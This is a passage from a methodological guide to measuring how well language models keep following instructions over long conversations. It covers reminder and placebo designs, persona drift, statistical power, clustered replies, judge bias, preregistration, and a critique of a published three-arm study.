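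These arms separate most of those effects, using the earlier rule about giving prices in euros. The conversation has 40 filler turns, and the probe is message 41.

| Arm | User messages that state the rule | Replies between the latest statement and the probe |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 1 | 40 |
| One early reminder | 1 and 3 | 38 |
| One late reminder | 1 and 40 | 1 |
| Periodic reminders | 1, 11, 21 and 31 | 10 |
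| Every turn | 1 to 41 | 0 |
| Placebo reminder | 1, with a placebo in 40 | 40 |

The first two arms differ mainly in how many times the user states the rule. If the early reminder helps, emphasis is the likely reason, since the distance has hardly changed. The early and late arms state the rule the same number of times, so a difference between them comes from where the second statement appears in the conversation. The late and placebo arms have the same interruption at the same point, but only the late arm repeats the rule.

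The placebo should look like a reminder, for example "Reminder: all the rivers we have discussed are in Europe." The periodic and every-turn arms also need placebos, with the same number of inserted messages. In the no-reminder arm, ordinary neutral sentences fill the unused slots to keep the total length the same.

It's best to repeat the rule word for word, because a reworded reminder can become a complaint, such as "I already told you to use euros." Scripted filler replies keep the conversation history the same in every arm. If the model writes its own replies, the experimenter can copy the finished conversation and add either a late reminder or a placebo to each copy.

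The recovery test has no placebo, and the number of reminders depended on how often the model failed. One arm rewrote the violating replies without repeating the constraint, but this raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance at 50 turns to only 40.0%. The same model had complied 64% of the time when all the scripted replies obeyed the constraint, so the rewriting may not have worked well.

### What placebos have shown

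Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens, made up of two user messages, each with a scripted reply. The first message told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences. The second asked for a command with no introduction or formatting and gave an example. Three placebos had the same structure but asked for numbered lists, unit conversions or short headings. In another arm, the reminder's instructions appeared twice, once before the session and once right before the probe, but without the example.

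The table gives average scores for Claude Sonnet 5's answers to questions about itself after ten real coding sessions. As before, a typical assistant's answer scores 3.

| Inserted text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder | 2.91 |
| Instructions stated twice | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between 26% and 45% of the reminder's gain, although they contained nothing about preferences. Someone who compared the reminder only with no reminder would have credited that share to the reminder's content. Ding and colleagues put the reminder's advantage over a placebo at 0.91, but they chose the unit-conversion placebo. The advantage over the numbered-list placebo is 0.75.

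The reminder does more than interrupt the session, but it doesn't repeat anything the user said earlier. Its first message states a habit the model learned in training, so part of the gain comes from stating the rule at all. An earlier test with four older Claude models suggests that this part is large. Putting the statement about preferences in the system prompt, with the session between it and the probe, gave 80% to 90% of the gain from the full reminder placed after the session, so recency can account for at most a modest share of the gain in those models.

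#### Format rules that the placebo restored equally well

On strict output formats, the unit-conversion placebo raised compliance almost as much as the reminder did. Ding and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for outputs such as a table with exact column names or a data object with its keys in alphabetical order. A program checked the results after 20 sessions. The model complied 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the placebo.

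Neither insertion repeated the constraint, since the tested formats appeared only in the probe. The experiment in effect compared two placebos, and both raised compliance by about 8 points. Without an insertion, almost all failures were correct outputs inside unwanted code formatting. A plausible explanation is that a new exchange with a bare answer made the model less likely to add this formatting. The gain is somewhat uncertain because the difference between the reminder and no insertion was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.073).

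#### A placebo that did not help

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used plain text as the placebo and got a different result. The small model Qwen3-8B processed 200 records one at a time and had to number its replies. It counted perfectly until Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. Serval then inserted either the last correct count or a placebo with the same number of tokens, made up of a note that there was no tracking information and a row of dots. Serval fixed the design, the criteria and the main tests before the experiment, and used the same 20 sets of records in each arm.

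| Added after the irrelevant block | Runs with a counting error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text of equal length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Last correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The added length can't explain the repair, because the neutral text added just as much. The difference between the neutral text and no added text could be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). Serval warns that the reminder and the neutral text also differed in wording, so the number may not explain the whole repair.

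This is good evidence that a model can use information placed right before the request, but weaker evidence about constraints. The reminder in this test supplied nearly the whole answer, since the model only had to add one to the count, whereas a model reminded to use euros still has to find the price and convert it. Serval's program also provided the correct count, which a real user might not know.

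The two placebo results are compatible, because the exchange about unit conversions showed a model giving a short, bare answer and the row of dots contained no example reply. A placebo can match a reminder in size and position and still influence the replies by demonstrating a behaviour. Running two placebos, one with an example reply and one without, would help to separate the effect of the example from the effect of the interruption.

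### Once or in every turn

*DIAL* (2026), which mainly presents a way to adjust a model's internal states, includes a simple test of repetition. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to express a particular concept, such as characters from superhero stories, while answering ten requests in a row. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score was 1.44 at turn 1, 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10. Replies without any instruction scored 0.16, so by turn 10 the instruction had almost no effect. When the instruction appeared in every message, the score at turn 10 was still 1.27.

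Nearly two thirds of the fall came between the first turn and the second, which is hard to attribute to conversation length. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. If so, repeating it in each message gave the model a new instruction each time rather than refreshing a standing one. The model also wrote its own replies, so with repetition it had nine earlier examples of the concept to imitate. The experiment shows that repetition works in this setting, but it doesn't show why.

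Repeating a constraint in every turn doesn't always prevent decay. Robinette and colleagues found that decay still occurred when the scripted replies kept breaking the constraint. Repeating a long set of instructions can also make the model worse at other tasks. In another arm of the record-keeping test, Serval put the full rules before every record, and the model was supposed to flag records it had already seen. In all eight runs on the main test machine, it made an error in flagging within the first 25 records, but it made none over the same stretch when the rules weren't repeated. Length probably isn't the reason, since the irrelevant block was longer and caused no such jump in these errors. Eight runs are few, but the effect is large enough to justify checking other tasks in the conversation when testing a reminder.

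### Timing and content

A developer might prefer to send a reminder only when the model goes wrong. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared this with sending reminders on a fixed schedule in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the student's latest two replies, for a total between 0 and 54. The student's symptoms usually faded as the conversation went on.

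The fixed schedule had three reminders over 28 messages. In the triggered arms, a reminder followed whenever the total moved more than about 4.3 points from the first rating. There were three kinds of reminder. A pointer told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. A full restatement repeated the whole persona. For a behaviour-specific instruction, another model used the ratings and recent conversation to write two to four sentences on what the student should do differently.

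| Reminder | Timing | Typical number | Median change in score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | −21.0 | – |
| Pointer | Fixed | 3 | −15.5 | 22% |
| Pointer | Triggered | 5 | −15.2 | 27% |
| Full restatement | Fixed | 3 | −13.2 | 35% |
| Full restatement | Triggered | 4 | −12.9 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific | Triggered | 3 | −6.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the second rating, when the reminders could first have an effect. All five kinds of intervention slowed the decline, but none stopped it.

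Triggered timing had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule, even though the triggered arms usually received more reminders. This is a poor result for this trigger, but it doesn't show that timing is unimportant, because the threshold was so easy to cross that the reminders were hardly selective. A better comparison would pair each triggered conversation with one that receives the same number of reminders at random times.

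The full restatement did slightly better than the pointer. It was also much longer, and the experiment had no placebo text of either length, so the difference could be due to content, length or both.

The behaviour-specific instruction looks far better than the rest, but part of its advantage may come from the scoring. The model that wrote it was given the 18 symptoms that the judges rated and the target for each. The student may therefore have displayed those symptoms more reliably without portraying a person with ADHD more convincingly. The instruction also used a second model and new information about the conversation, and had no fixed-schedule version.

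The equivalent for a ban on bullet points would be "Your last reply contained a bulleted list. Use paragraphs." Robinette and colleagues tried something similar in their recovery test, explaining what was wrong with the previous reply before repeating the constraint. At 50 turns, Gemma 2 27B complied 75.7% of the time with the explanation and 76.4% without it. For Llama 3 70B, compliance was 86.1% with the explanation and 82.5% without it. Specific feedback may therefore matter less when the constraint is already simple and precise.

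### A model of drift and recovery

If a reminder works only briefly, a developer has to keep repeating it. Dongre and colleagues propose an equation that could describe this. They compare the model under test with GPT-4.1, which they use as a reference for staying on task. At turn *t*, both receive the same conversation, and *D*ₜ measures how far apart their probabilities for the next tokens are. The equation is

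*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic change from one turn to the next, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is positive when the divergence *D* is small and negative when *D* is large, *D* settles around an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. Regular reminders should lower that equilibrium.

To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the changes:

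*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

The estimated equilibrium is −*a*/*b*, the value of *D* at which the expected change is zero. With reminders, this estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent across models, but their estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The slope *b* also determines how long a single push lasts. Moving *D*ₜ to the right-hand side gives

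*D*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + (1 + *b*)*D*ₜ + noise

Suppose one reminder lowers *D* by 10 and then has no further direct effect. If *b* is −0.2, 80% of the remaining reduction carries over each turn, so 8 points remain after one turn and about 3.3 after five. If *b* is −1, nothing remains after one turn.

For Llama-3.1-70B, *b* was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, so almost none of a deviation carried over from one turn to the next. Random scores around a fixed average would also give a slope near −1, so a negative slope is weak evidence that something pulls the model back on course. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, *b* was −2.44, which would make the estimated equilibrium unstable, with each deviation 44% larger than the last and opposite in sign. Such erratic estimates aren't surprising, because the rewriting task lasts eight turns and so gives only seven changes per conversation to fit.

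The equation is still useful for thinking about reminders. A reminder that stays in the conversation can keep influencing every later reply, which would lower *a*. Once the developer deletes the reminder, it can affect later replies only through the replies it has already influenced.

### How long a reminder lasts

Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after one reply, and its effect faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by 0.55 points on average from one rating to the next when a pointer came between them, and rose by 0.82 when a full restatement did. Without a reminder between ratings, it fell by 4.77 and 5.19 points, respectively.

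Those last two figures include the steep initial decline, before any reminder. The arm without reminders lost roughly 8 points in that first interval. If the other arms did the same, they lost 3 to 4 points on average in later intervals without a reminder. That is still more than the 2.4 points per interval lost in the arm without reminders, so part of each gain seems to have disappeared within a few messages.

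Extra runs with five reminders instead of three support this reading. Only the five-reminder runs had a reminder just before the sixth rating, and they scored 3.4 points higher with pointers and 4.6 higher with full restatements. Both sets of runs had a reminder just before the seventh rating, and the gaps were only 1.3 and 0.3 points. The most recent reminder seems to matter much more than how many came before it, at least when the developer deletes the earlier ones.

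Serval tested a single correction that stayed out of the later history in the same way. After the first counting error, the model received the correct count once, while the irrelevant blocks continued. Fifteen runs contained an error and could therefore show a recovery:

- In five, the model never returned to the correct count.
- In one, it recovered but went wrong again within five records.
- In four, it counted correctly for at least five records and relapsed later.
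- In four, it recovered and stayed correct to the end.
- One run ended too soon after the correction to tell.

Serval predicted that most runs would recover and then relapse. Four of 15 did (95% confidence interval 8% to 55%), so the result is inconclusive. Four other runs recovered and did not relapse, but one of them recovered only about 20 records before the end, so it is weaker evidence of a lasting recovery than the other three.

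In contrast, Ding and colleagues found that a reminder's effect did not fade over much longer distances. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they inserted up to 20 routine turns between the reminder and the probe, and all five probes received the top score at every distance. With Claude Sonnet 5, the score stayed near the top for 100 assistant messages after a single reminder, and repeating the reminder every 30 messages made no visible difference. But a restatement of the session's original goal, which was unrelated to the scored behaviour, lost its effect over the same distance.

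The 100 messages may cover only a dozen or so user turns, because a coding agent can send many messages for each request. One of the sessions averaged about eight agent steps per user turn. Scores near the maximum can also hide a decline in the reminder's influence, because the model may need much less than the reminder's full effect to get a 3.

The same study's results suggest that the effect of an interruption fades even when the effect of a reminder's content lasts. On strict formats, compliance right after the insertion was 12.9 points higher with the reminder and 15.0 points higher with the unit-conversion placebo than with neither. A hundred messages later, the reminder's advantage had fallen to 3.3 points and the placebo's had disappeared. On the main score, the reminder led the placebo by 0.83 immediately and by 0.99 at the longer distance.

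Reminders have no typical lifetime. In a recent Claude model, a reminder that stays in the input and directly addresses the scored behaviour can keep working for at least 100 messages, while one that the developer removes may do little after the next few replies. The experiments also differ in models, tasks and scoring, so removal may not be the only reason for the difference.

An experimenter can measure how long a reminder's effect lasts by placing the reminder 0, 1, 5, 20 or 40 replies before the probe. Matching arms get a placebo at the same places. The filler replies should be scripted and identical. If the model writes them, the reminder may produce several compliant replies that the model then imitates, so the reminder's effect seems to last. To check for this, the experimenter can replace the reminder with neutral text of the same length in a copy of the conversation and keep the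 model's replies. If compliance stays high, the replies are sustaining it without the reminder.

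## Sample size and analysis

All of these designs produce a long list of replies, each scored 1 for compliance or 0 for a violation and labeled with its arm, probe and model. The analysis must use this list to estimate how one planned change affects compliance, with a realistic margin of error.

### Differences on the same probes

The simplest estimate compares two arms probe by probe. In this invented example, a model told not to use bullet points replies to each of four probes ten times after a short conversation and ten times after a long one.

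| Probe | Short | Long | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a rental deposit | 100% | 90% | −10 |
| Compare three job offers | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| Write a moving-day checklist | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Give the price of a train ticket | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 77.5% | 67.5% | −10 |

If the experimenter treats the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 22 points, because the probes differ widely in difficulty. Subtracting within each probe removes that variation and reduces the standard error to about 4 points, which is the standard deviation of the last column divided by the square root of the number of probes. Four probes are still far too few, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 23-point fall to a 3-point rise.

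Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that on a test of 164 programming questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing and by 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers per question reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points. Probe difficulty is probably even more strongly correlated between two arms of one model than between two models, so pairing should help at least as much here.

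For a fixed number of replies, adding probes usually reduces the error more than collecting extra replies to each probe. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer per question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature zero, a probe with 90% compliance tends to score 100%, and it may still score 100% if a long conversation lowers the rate to 60%.

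To estimate the interaction between length and filler type, the experimenter computes (long A − short A) − (long B − short B) for each probe and averages the results. This estimate includes the noise from four compliance rates instead of two, so detecting an interaction requires a large sample.

### A model for all the arms at once

With more than a few arms, a logistic regression uses the data better than a series of subtractions. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that a reply complies:

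log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*₁*L* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃*F* + *β*₄*R* + *β*₅*LF* + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*L* + *m*ⱼ

- *p* is the probability that model *j* complies on probe *i*.
- *L* is the total length and *D* the instruction distance, both in units of 8,000 tokens.
- *F* is 0 for one type of filler and 1 for the other. An arm without filler has no filler type, so the shortest arms in this model need a little of each.
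- *R* is the number of reminders. Placebo reminders count as zero.
- *LF* is *L* times *F*, and *β*₅ is the interaction between length and filler type.
- *u*ᵢ is how easy the probe is, and *v*ᵢ is how much more or less than average length affects it.
- *m*ⱼ is how readily the model complies in general.

The regression omits position because length and distance already determine it. *β*₁ is the effect of adding 8,000 tokens before the constraint (with the first type of filler), and *β*₂ is the effect of moving the constraint 8,000 tokens earlier in a conversation of fixed length. A late reminder changes both *R* and *D*, so the data must also include an early reminder to separate their effects.

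Suppose that *β*₂ is −0.81. Moving the constraint back by 8,000 tokens then multiplies the odds of compliance by e^−0.81, or about 0.44. For a probe with 90% compliance, the odds fall from 9 to 4, so compliance drops by 10 points to 80%. The loss varies by probe, as in the earlier example with the capital of Peru and the job offers, so a single figure in percentage points must be an average. To get it, the experimenter computes the predicted compliance for every probe and model at both distances and averages the differences between the two.

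*Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), a preregistered comparison of ways to organise a wiki for AI agents, used a model with an effect for each question but no *v*ᵢ term. That works if a change of arm affects all questions about equally. But length may well sharply reduce compliance with a request for a checklist and have no effect on a question about a ticket price, and then a model without *v*ᵢ gives margins of error that are too narrow. Distance and reminders can need similar terms.

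The *m*ⱼ can be either a separate constant for each model or a random effect, which treats the tested models as a sample from a larger population. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted random effects to 29,923 results from 54 models. Three or four models are too few to estimate how much models in general vary, so a small experiment should use constants and report the effect of length for each model separately.

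Probes can also be treated as either fixed or random effects. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for models of this type in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have a larger margin of error, because another set of questions might have been harder. A claim that length lowers compliance is nearly always about the wider population, so probes should be treated as random effects.

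### How many trials

Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that is really there. To detect a difference between two compliance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent trials. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200. For an interaction, the bracket contains all four cells and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two falls.

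| What the experiment should detect | Trials per arm or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 80% | 200 | 400 |
| A fall from 90% to 85% | 680 | 1,360 |
| A fall from 90% to 80% with one filler and no fall with the other | 340 | 1,360 |
| A fall from 90% to 80% with one filler and to 85% with the other | 1,470 | 5,880 |

The last row describes the most realistic test of whether filler type matters, but few experimenters will want to pay for it. A cheaper plan is to estimate the drop for each filler type with its margin of error, and not claim which drop is larger.

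Many published cells have far fewer trials. With 30 trials, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such cells has a margin of 25 points. An experiment with 30 trials per arm would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about one time in five.

The formula does not account for pairing, which lowers the number of trials needed, or clustering, which raises it. Simulation can account for both. The experimenter generates a few thousand data sets with the expected effect and the variation between probes seen in a pilot, runs the planned analysis on each, and counts how often the analysis detects the effect. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes the formula and a simple simulation for two models with correlated results.

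### Replies that are not independent

Ten replies to one probe contain less information than one reply to each of ten probes. Temkit's experiment on yes-or-no verdicts shows how much this matters. It produced 8,387 observations, each a shift in verdicts for one combination of item, model and history, but from only 63 items, or about 133 observations per item. The correlation between observations on the same item was 0.066, which sounds negligible. The usual formula for the effective number of observations is

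*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of observations per item and *ρ* is the correlation. The denominator is 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7, which leaves about 870 effective observations by Temkit's calculation. Collecting ten times as much data on the same items would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 63 / 0.066, or about 955.

Temkit corrected only for items because the correlation within models was smaller, at 0.026. But with only 12 models and about 700 observations per model, this smaller correlation reduces the effective sample size more. Correcting for both items and models leaves roughly 300 effective observations for a claim about language models in general. The figure of 870, which corrects only for items, is right for a claim about those 12 models.

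Clustering can matter in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks most questions in six wordings but counts each question, not each wording, as the independent unit.

In a compliance experiment, replies can also share a filler script. An experimenter who collects 500 replies after the same 40-turn conversation about rivers learns a lot about that conversation but little about 40-turn conversations in general. The experimenter should write several scripts and either include an effect for each script in the statistical model or use a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis many times on random samples of whole scripts and probes.

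Kaplan's null test is an easy way to check all of this. It compares two independent samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. In a compliance experiment, that means running one arm twice. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between the two runs, its margins are too narrow.

### Why regression cannot separate turns from tokens

When every turn is about equally long, putting both turns and tokens into a regression doesn't separate them. The software will still print two coefficients. Here are two possible sets of results from the same three arms, with invented numbers:

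| Turns | Tokens | Compliance, first set | Compliance, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,100 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 3,900 | 80% | 81% |
| 40 | 8,100 | 60% | 60% |

A straight-line regression on the first set gives a drop of exactly 1 point per turn and no effect of tokens. On the second set, it gives a drop of 5 points per 1,000 tokens and no effect of turns. A one-point change in one cell reverses the conclusion, even though the margin of error for that cell, with 200 trials, is more than 5 points. The result is this sensitive because the regression can separate turns from tokens only through the small departures from 200 tokens per turn.

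Adding trials is an inefficient way to separate the effects of turns and tokens when the two are strongly correlated. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times as large as it would be with no correlation, so the experimenter needs about 50 times as many trials for the same precision. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a regression in which tokens predict failure and turn depth doesn't, but to interpret this result, a reader needs to know how far the two varied independently. An experimenter can avoid the problem by including arms that divide the same text into different numbers of turns.

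### Floors and ceilings

If all 30 replies in an arm comply, the simplest formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Gamage uses, gives a more sensible range of 89% to 100%. Logistic regression has a related problem, because the best-fitting coefficient for such an arm can be infinite. A Bayesian version of the model avoids this by pulling extreme estimates towards the average.

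If a model rarely follows an instruction even in the shortest conversation, compliance has too little room to fall for any analysis to measure a decline. In one arm of Gamage's experiment, Qwen 3.5 obeyed a ban on bullet points only 10% of the time in the shortest conversation, so the data couldn't show whether the ban would have weakened faster than other rules. It is better to drop such probes during the pilot, because dropping them after seeing the main results favours whichever arm did better by chance.

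### Replies that cannot be scored

Some replies are empty, truncated or impossible for the checker to read. Leaving them out is harmless only if they resemble the rest, which is doubtful when one arm has more of them. Suppose that each arm has 200 replies:

| | Comply | Violate | Unscorable | Compliance without the unscorable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 180 | 18 | 2 | 91% |
| Long | 150 | 30 | 20 | 83% |

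The apparent fall is 8 points. It would be 5 points if all the unscorable long replies complied and none of the unscorable short ones did, and 16 points in the opposite case. Reporting this range takes little effort and shows how much the conclusion depends on the unscorable replies.

Temkit's parser, which extracts a yes or no verdict from each reply, failed on 9.7% of replies without a history and 6.3% to 7.4% of those with one, often because the model had answered that it depends. The average effect was −0.17 standard deviations, with bounds of −0.025 and −0.32 under worst-case assumptions about the unparsed replies. An earlier version of the parser was biased toward "no", and correcting it moved 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes" and made the effect larger. In Ding and colleagues' test of how well models continued a coding task, the real history gave a significant advantage on all three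 models, but on only one after they scored missing and unreadable actions as zero.

The analysis needs a separate rule for truncated replies, because truncation can raise or lower compliance scores. A reply cut off halfway has less text in which to break a ban on bullet points, but it will fail an instruction to end with a particular word. The best remedy is to set a generous output limit and count the truncated replies in each arm. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) lists both truncation and readable replies for every configuration it compares.

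### Judges that make more mistakes in one arm

A judge that is equally unreliable in every arm does limited harm. Let *T* be the true compliance rate, *s* the share of compliant replies that the judge passes and *c* the share of violations it catches. The rate the judge reports is

*Ts* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *c*)

If *s* and *c* are the same in both arms, the reported fall is the true fall times (*s* + *c* − 1). Kaplan is nearly right that a judge's constant biases cancel in a comparison, but they still shrink the reported difference.

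Reply length can break the symmetry. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, four Claude models wrote replies about 4.5 to 7 times as long after real sessions as after filler, even when both replies met the required format. A judge may overlook a violation in a long reply that it would catch in a short one. In this invented example, the judge passes 95% of compliant replies throughout:

| | Short replies | Long replies | Fall |
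|---|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Judge catches 90% of violations in both | 86.5% | 78% | 8.5 points |
| Judge catches 90% in short replies and 60% in long ones | 86.5% | 84% | 2.5 points |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates *s* and *c* from replies that people have labelled, then replaces the reported rate *r* with the corrected rate (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1). But if the labels in this example come only from the short replies, the corrected fall is still just 3 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions and found that the judges marked one model's biology answers much more accurately than the other's. A shared correction then produced a difference in the wrong direction, with high confidence. People should therefore label a sample of replies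 from every arm, without knowing which arm each reply came from.

Whether to add judges or probes depends on what the experiment estimates. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of judge caused 44% of the variance in a safety score, and that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Kaplan found that more questions help more than a better judge. The findings probably differ because Messing estimates a score and Kaplan estimates a change in score, where a judge's general strictness mostly cancels out. A compliance experiment resembles Kaplan's, but a pilot with two or three judges would show whether to add judges or probes.

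### Claiming that there is no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that length is harmless. To claim that, the experimenter must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 5 points, the claim holds when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because a large fall and a large rise are tested separately, each at the 5% level. With 90% compliance in both arms, this takes about 620 independent trials per arm for 80% power. A margin of 10 points takes about 155, but few users would consider a 10-point loss negligible.

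The margin should be small compared with the effects under discussion. To test whether summarising a session changes a model's drift, Ding and colleagues set a margin of ±0.08 in advance, about half the average drift they measured. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* compares each interval with a band of ±0.05 and has a separate class for unresolved differences, so that an imprecise result is not counted as a null one.

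Results close to the margin can depend on how the experimenter handles missing replies. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether two aids that tell an agent when to stop searching work at least as well together as separately, allowing a loss of 0.05. For Qwen3-8B, the lower end of the interval was −0.054, so the test failed. After the researchers repaired answers that the scoring program couldn't read, the lower end was −0.020 and the test passed.

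### What to write down in advance

Ding and colleagues published digital fingerprints of 15 planning documents. They point out that a fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a document, not that its authors wrote it before collecting the data. A public registry that records the date solves this. The plan should state:

1. The main comparison, as a subtraction between named arms, and the result that would count against the hypothesis.
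2. The exact constraint, probes, filler scripts, model versions and temperature.
3. The number of probes, scripts and replies, with the power calculation and a rule for when to stop.
4. The checker or judge, and how to count truncated and unreadable replies.
5. The full regression formula, including which effects are random.
6. The equivalence margin.
7. The correction for multiple tests. Holm's method, for example, multiplies the smallest of ten *p*-values by ten, the next by nine and so on, and stops at the first that is no longer significant.
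8. The rules for excluding a probe or model, based only on the pilot.

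## Checking a published three-arm study

The same checks apply to other people's experiments. Gamage's study of prohibitions and requirements is good practice because it uses several of the controls described so far and reports enough numbers to recompute its main claims. Gamage concludes that as a conversation grows, models follow prohibitions, such as "never use bullet points", less often but keep following requirements, such as "include the incident number".

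### The design

The model plays an assistant to a software team that is debugging a web application.

1. At turn 2, the model opens a policy file with eight formatting rules, of which three are requirements and five are prohibitions.
2. The debugging continues, with scripted results from the model's tools, until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25.
3. The user then asks for a detailed technical summary of the incident, in the same words at every depth.
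4. A program searches the summary for violations of each rule.

The first arm adds no text. The second adds descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, averaging 482 tokens each, or just under 10,000 in all. The third adds neutral descriptions of similar size. Most combinations of model, depth and arm have 30 trials. Gamage reports 4,416 trials on 12 models, but the paper's per-model counts add up to 4,776. The difference, 360, equals the number of trials for a typical model.

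The fixed request and the automatic checker are good choices. The first two arms share a conversation history, so a difference between them can't come from the model's earlier replies.

The request isn't equally hard at every depth, though. The model has to use details from the logs and files it has already reviewed, and by turn 25 it has probably reviewed more of them. A longer summary gives the model more chances to use a bullet point, and Gamage notes that the scores don't adjust for length.

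The experiment has no fresh-context baseline. The paper's conclusion describes a model that obeys at turn 1 and fails by turn 11, but the earliest measurement is at turn 5. The experiment also has no baseline without the constraint, so we can't tell how often the summaries would have avoided the word "however" anyway. Finally, the paper is about rules in system prompts, but the model reads these rules in a file and may treat them as less authoritative there.

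### The bullet-point ban in Mistral Large 3

Gamage's main example is Mistral Large 3. The table gives its compliance rates.

| Turn | No bullet points, no added text | No bullet points, tool descriptions added | Difference | Incident number, both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% | −23 | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 0 | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% | 0 | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% | +10 | 100% |
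| 20 | 27% | 33% | +6 | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 100% |

Compliance with the ban falls by 53 points without any added text, far more than chance could plausibly produce. The added text lowers compliance by 23 points at turn 5 but does not consistently lower it after that. Averaged over the six depths, the reduction is about 1 point. Even the 23-point gap is uncertain, because with 30 trials per cell its margin of error is about 24 points.

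Other models responded differently. The tool descriptions lowered compliance with the ban by an average of 23 points in Qwen 3.5 and 20 points in Nemotron 120B, while Gemma 4 31B complied almost perfectly in both arms.

### Whether the number of tokens is the cause

Gamage identifies token volume as the main predictor of failure. In a regression on token volume and turn depth, the token coefficient was clearly positive (*p* = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸) and the turn coefficient was not distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.78). But tokens and turns rise together within each arm. If the regression pooled the arms, it could separate their effects mainly through the 10,000 added tokens, all of which were tool descriptions. The token coefficient would then include any effect of the tools themselves.

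The Mistral results allow a simple check. Gamage equates 10.6 turns with about 15,000 tokens, or roughly 1,400 tokens per turn, so the tool descriptions are worth about seven turns. If volume caused the decline, compliance at turn 10 with the descriptions should match compliance at turn 17 without them, which is about 32%. It was 53%, the same as at turn 10 without them. (If the 15,000 tokens already include the tool descriptions, each turn is shorter and the mismatch is larger.)

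The position of the added text may explain part of this. A chat template for a Mistral 3 model on Hugging Face puts tool descriptions before all the messages. If Gamage's Mistral endpoint did the same, the descriptions came before the policy file and raised the total length without changing the instruction distance, whereas going from turn 5 to turn 25 raised both. The Mistral results would then suggest that length alone does little harm and that the decline comes from distance, the number of turns or the model's own earlier replies.

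#### What the neutral arm adds

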